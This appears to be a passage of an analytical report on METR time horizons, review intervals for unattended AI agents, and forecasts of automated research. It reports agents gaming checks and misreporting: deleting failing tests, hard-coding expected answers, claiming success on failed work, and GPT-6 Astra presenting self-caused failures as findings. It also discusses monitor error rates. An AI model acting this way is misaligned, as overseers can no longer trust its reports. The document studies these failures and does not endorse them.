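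The choice between the spline and the straight line matters mostly for the history of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian's spline predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve of their measures, but much of the advantage came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also accept the exponential trend, which their method doesn't test.

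Besides time horizons, their method gives each model an ability score α. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the method's improved horizon estimates did. METR's trend may therefore be a better record of the growth in models' general software ability than of the exact length of task they can complete.

The shape of *f* is a bigger problem for very long tasks. The longest tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take people about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect longer ones to follow the same line. If *f* is flat between one week and one month, a small improvement could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If it is steep, the horizon could stay at a week through several generations of models. Applying their method to METR's new, longer tasks would help show whether *f* is flat or steep in this range.

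Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as much of an improvement as going from 20 hours to 40. His argument is compatible with task length having doubled on METR's tasks, but it is a reason not to say that capability itself has doubled.

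METR treats the human completion times as exactly known. For the second check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. This uncertainty came from three sources: failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks for which METR had only an estimate.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
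|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer |
| Make all human times wrong by as much as people typically differ | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks equally would not change it at all. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, every horizon is too short by the same factor, so correcting the error moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 either way would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours, but at the latest doubling time it amounts to only about four months of progress.

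Failed human attempts resemble censored runs, because someone who gives up after ten hours would probably have needed longer to finish. Leaving these attempts out makes the task seem shorter than it is. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know much less about a task than someone who does similar work every day.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, while the short ones would be about right. This error would grow with task length and change the slope of the trend. Apart from that, the speed of the trend looks well supported for tasks like METR's, but the size of any single horizon does not.

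### Difficulty, not running time

According to METR, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, using human time as the unit, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

An agent can be deployed for much longer than its model's time horizon. In the first Project Vend, the agent ran for about a month on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which has a time horizon of one hour.

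A long horizon also gives no direct evidence about long runs. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour human task in ten hours, before a supplier has had time to change a price. METR expected about 1,000 runs of its earlier suite to take about a day if nothing broke, so those runs cannot have lasted for weeks.

Agents can also complete projects far longer than their horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than one would expect from the horizon alone. However, both were well-specified software tasks, and the compiler agents split the work across many sessions, so no agent had to stay coherent for the whole project.

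### A month of five-minute jobs

METR's definition of a task is the main reason we can't use a horizon to predict how an agent would do in its third week at the tea shop. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve the problems in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

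The tea shop fits neither description well. Its jobs are short, but they depend on one another, so the owner could not hand a month of them to 900 strangers. Suppose the agent does 30 jobs a day and each would take a person five minutes. That comes to 900 jobs and 75 hours of human work in a month. The invented agent with a 40-hour horizon could then have any of three forecasts, all from the same curve:

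| Way of counting the month | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 900 separate jobs | 99.5% success on each, so about four failures |
| 900 jobs, of which none may fail | 1.4% chance of success |
| One task of 75 hours | 37% chance of success |

The first count ignores that one failure can lead to others. The second also assumes that failures are independent, and it ignores recovery. The third treats the month as equal in difficulty to a 75-hour programming project, although no single job in it is difficult. To choose between them, an evaluator would need to know how often one lapse causes the next and how soon the agent repairs a lapse. Those are the failure and recovery rates of the two-state model, and neither can be calculated from a time horizon.

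METR's test conditions also differ from shopkeeping. Each run begins with a clean start and complete instructions, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer, who has little context, could do in two hours. An agent in its third week has a great deal of context, some of it outdated or wrong. METR also scores each run on its result, so an agent that makes a mistake and repairs the damage scores the same as one that never made a mistake.

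In principle, METR could add a month of shopkeeping to its suite, since the work can't be split into independent pieces. It would first have to decide what counts as success. A program could easily check for a minimum profit, but that would measure business skill as well as coherence, as the simulated businesses do. The length of the task would also be unclear, because human working time leaves out waiting. A skilled person might do the work in 75 hours, but couldn't finish it in two weeks by working twice as fast, because the tea takes three weeks to arrive.

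In March 2025, the best agents could complete half of METR's one-hour tasks, but METR wrote that they still couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Most of the individual tasks in that job take much less than an hour.

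## What follows for forecasts of agents working unattended?

The simplest forecast extends METR's trend. If the 50% time horizon is now about 40 hours and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a longer target after

months = *D* × log₂(target in hours / 40).

Going from 40 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes two doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 5.6. The table counts from November 2026, using both METR's latest doubling time and the slower one it first published.

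| Doubling time | Working month (160 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months (June 2027) | 20 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 14 months (January 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |

The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon is between 17 and 92 hours, the faster trend reaches a working month in 3 to 12 months. These forecasts are also for a 50% chance of success. If the success curve keeps the slope METR found in its first study, agents reach an 80% chance of success at the same task lengths about eight months later.

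A forecast that agents will reach a time horizon of one working year would be hard to check. METR would need tasks that take people a year, and timing three people on just one of them would take three years of skilled work.

Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon stops being meaningful at these lengths. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long software project is much easier to split, and a year-long one should nearly always be split. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

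She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding more of it than the written tasks convey. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand more than their own tasks might take two months. A colleague of hers has instead proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

The Fermat proof supports Cotra's argument, since dozens of agents completed it by working on separate theorems. The tea shop is a harder case because its work already comes in small pieces, and the agent goes wrong by losing track of how they affect one another.

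### How often should someone check?

The tea shop's owner wants to know how long the agent can go without a review, and for that a time horizon is little help. Suppose the hazard is 0.024 serious lapses per day, as in the ten invented shops, and that it stays constant. If the owner accepts a 5% chance that the agent goes wrong before the next review, the time between reviews is

−ln(0.95) / 0.024 ≈ 2.1 days.

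| Hazard per day | Review interval, 5% tolerance | Review interval, 1% tolerance | Failures per day among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 22 hours | 4 hours | 56 |
| 0.024 | 2.1 days | 10 hours | 24 |
| 0.008 | 6.4 days | 30 hours | 8 |
| 0.0017 | 30 days | 6 days | 1.7 |

The first and third rows are the ends of the 95% confidence interval for the ten shops, so an owner who had tested ten shops for a month would still not know whether to check every day or every week. Leaving the agent alone for a month at the same tolerance requires a hazard of 0.0017, 14 times lower than 0.024.

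Reviews shorten lapses but don't prevent them. At a rate of 0.024 serious lapses per day, a shop has about nine a year, however often its owner reviews it. If each review finds and repairs every problem, a company with 1,000 shops has about 25 in a serious lapse at any moment when it reviews them every two days, and about 150 when it reviews them every two weeks.

The best interval depends on what an unnoticed failure costs. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *d* the damage per day until someone notices, and *λ* the hazard. With reviews every *T* days, a failure goes unnoticed for about *T*/2 days on average, so the daily cost is roughly

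*c*/*T* + *λdT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λd*). This works as long as failures are rare within one interval. If a review costs $10 and an unnoticed failure costs $100 a day, the owner should check about every three days. At $1,000 a day, the interval falls to 22 hours.

The best interval between checks varies inversely with the square root of the hazard, so better agents reduce the need for supervision less than one might expect. If the hazard falls to a tenth, the interval grows only from three days to nine.

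Some damage happens before anyone can react. If each lapse also loses $500 this way, for example through a payment to the wrong account, that adds $12 a day on average, and no review schedule reduces it. Limiting payments or requiring a person to approve each one would help. The owner could then review routine emails twice a week and still approve every large order.

Automatic monitoring could lengthen the interval by catching lapses sooner, but only if it raises few false alarms. In the test of model judges on 600 programming runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, and its results imply that it also flagged about 55% of the sound runs. About half the runs in that test had failed, whereas only 24 of 1,000 tea shops fail on a given day. A monitor with the same error rates would catch about 20 of those 24 failures and raise more than 500 false alarms. A monitor designed for shops might do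 much better, but its owner would have to test it on a sample in which failures are as rare as in practice.

The daily count of 24 is also an average. If the shops fail independently, most days will have between 14 and 34 failures. But all the agents use the same model and harness, so a faulty update could disable hundreds at once, even if the average over a year stayed the same. A company could limit this risk by updating a few shops first.

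Even so, agents can be worth using long before they can work unattended. If each shop needs one review every 2.1 days, 1,000 shops need about 470 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, those reviews take 78 hours. People would need 2,500 hours a day to do the shops' jobs themselves, at 30 jobs per shop and five minutes per job.

### What happened to earlier forecasts?

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a good test of extrapolation, because she gave numbers in advance. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at around 15 and 40 hours.

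In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. METR estimates that each of these tasks takes people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra guessed the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, though she doubted her colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure it.

In November, METR reported a time horizon of one working week, which is 1.7 times her January median and at most two fifths of her March guess. At the latest doubling time, her January forecast was just under three months behind this result and her March forecast is almost five months ahead of it. The result is provisional because developers have released newer models and METR has changed its tasks. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also so uncertain that the January median could turn out to be right.

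Her January forecast was low mainly because of the doubling time it assumed. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 18 hours by the end of 2026. The 4.3-month doubling time that METR published two weeks after her forecast gives 41 hours.

Many other forecasters made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the new, faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

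The most aggressive forecasts were closer, though somewhat too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February and had raised this to about 75% by July.

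The forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This record gives some reason to trust a fast trend in what models can do, but not to assume that companies' use of them follows the same trend.

### The argument for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects its scenario to arrive roughly on time. Its forecasts started from METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates the date of the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because the time horizon was doubling faster than he had thought.

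After seeing Opus 4.6, he also cut the 80% horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The trend line is no basis for choosing one year over three, so the forecast depends on judgement as well as data.

By August, the group considered this a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which gives

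5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. The method avoids the question of task length, but it is sensitive to the present uplift. Anthropic employees had estimated their own at 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 45. In their overall forecasts, the three authors' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

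In November, the group moved its dates earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

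All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their best argument is that better models speed up research, which produces still better models, so a forecast that assumes a constant pace will predict dates that are too late. They also point out that several methods that ignore this feedback still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. By the same argument, faster research would also solve the problem of coherence in unattended agents, whatever causes it.

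However, much of the new forecast depends on one piece of evidence that outsiders can't check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The methods also don't independently confirm one another, since several use the same acceleration estimate or Anthropic's own figures.

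Automating research is also different from running a shop alone. An AI research team could succeed with agents that restart every few hours, because a failed experiment can be repeated. The forecasts measure the speed of research and don't use any measurement of how long one agent stays coherent, so they support a date for unattended work only if research progress carries over to that kind of work.

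### Organisations and work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

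On this view, a lower hazard would not be enough for the tea shop's owner to stop checking. The owner would also need an insurer that accepts the risk, a bank that lets software make payments, and a rule about who compensates a customer for a mistake. The people who must agree to these arrangements may want a year of records first.

But companies have been quick to buy AI. According to Todd, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. This spending is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' position if most customers still supervise the work, which revenue figures don't measure.

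They also argue that there is a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their tests, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's November results showed a similar gap. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised but that much more work was needed to understand the gap, according to Newsroom America.

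Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested whether success on benchmarks transfers to its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Evaluators held the models' work to the same standards as an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

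*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. The paper counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with information.

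GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent that made this mistake on the first day of a month-long project could spend the next four weeks studying a result it had caused itself.

In November, Hong repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but neither met the standard for an employee. This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how ready a model is to replace someone at work.

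The test may understate progress, however. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will never show that a model has automated anything. The score also covers only one small organisation, and it shows little about whether agents decline over time because most of the tasks are much shorter than a week.

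In a larger test of paid work, agents still fail most projects but are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, partly because of a better harness.

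Newer models do much better on a simulated working day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models had to keep up with changing duties and follow an organisation's rules for nine hours. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed less than 20%. If each day's outcome were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete five days in a row about 16% of the time.

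ORGWorld's failure rate of 30% a day doesn't contradict METR's time horizon of a working week. Each of METR's tasks has one result to deliver, whereas an office day in ORGWorld can fail because of one broken rule. A failed day may also do little harm, so the 30% doesn't measure the daily risk of serious incoherence. But a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone would learn more from ORGWorld than from the time horizon.

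### Do long unattended runs work at all?

Gorman goes further than Kapoor and colleagues and argues that programming agents are highly unlikely to run reliably for long periods. He says that an agent reports success on a task it has failed, and the next task depends on the faulty work, so errors compound. Agents may hide the problem by deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer directly into the program.

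He supports this with mutation testing, which means deliberately adding small faults to a program and checking whether its tests fail. If the tests still pass, they could also have missed the agent's real faults. He says mutation testing usually shows a high chance that supposedly finished code is broken without its owner realising. His post gives no failure rate, but his explanation is consistent with FeatureArc, where agents rarely noticed their earlier errors.

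His conclusion that nobody has corroborated a reliable long run is too strong if it refers to single successes. The agents in the second Fermat project worked for over a day without a researcher directing them, and they couldn't have passed Lean's check by deleting it or by claiming to have finished.

Gorman's argument is stronger if "reliable" means how often such runs succeed. Anthropic's first Fermat attempts failed, and two successes don't establish a success rate. The tea shop also has no such check. His case is therefore persuasive for work that nobody can check quickly, but it does little to support his prediction that no similar technology will ever manage long runs.

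The three positions are mostly compatible. Agents could soon do a month of well-checked programming alone, as the trend suggests, and shops could still keep a person in charge for years. The positions are harder to reconcile on whether faster AI research will also make agents dependable in work where mistakes take weeks to appear.

### Which inputs are missing?

Forecasting when companies will leave agents unattended requires both a time horizon and the quantities an owner uses to set a review interval. Those quantities need to be measured on successive models to show their trends.

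| Input | What it affects | Measurements so far |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at a given success rate | Which jobs an agent can do | METR's series, covering models since 2019 |
| Success on real work | Whether benchmark gains carry over | Successive models on freelance projects; two rounds at Epoch AI |
| Recovery rate | How long lapses last | A few models on short tasks |
| Hazard over days and weeks | Time between reviews | Separate tests with different rules; no trend |
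| Hazard late in a run | Whether a good first week is reassuring | No trend |
| Time until someone notices | Damage per lapse | Examples from failed runs; no trend |
| Cost of a lapse | How much risk is acceptable | Individual incidents; no trend |
| Failures shared by copies of an agent | The worst day for a large company | No trend |

Nobody has yet measured the last five over time. For recovery, the closest thing to a trend is the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short computer tasks. Vending-Bench 2 covers many generations of models, but it measures their bank balances rather than a hazard rate.

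Without these measurements, a forecaster has to guess how the hazard will change as the time horizon grows. Suppose the horizon reaches a working year in July 2028. If the tea shop's hazard has halved each time the horizon doubled, the owner could wait 107 days between reviews at the same 5% tolerance. If the hazard hasn't changed, the owner would still need to review every two days.
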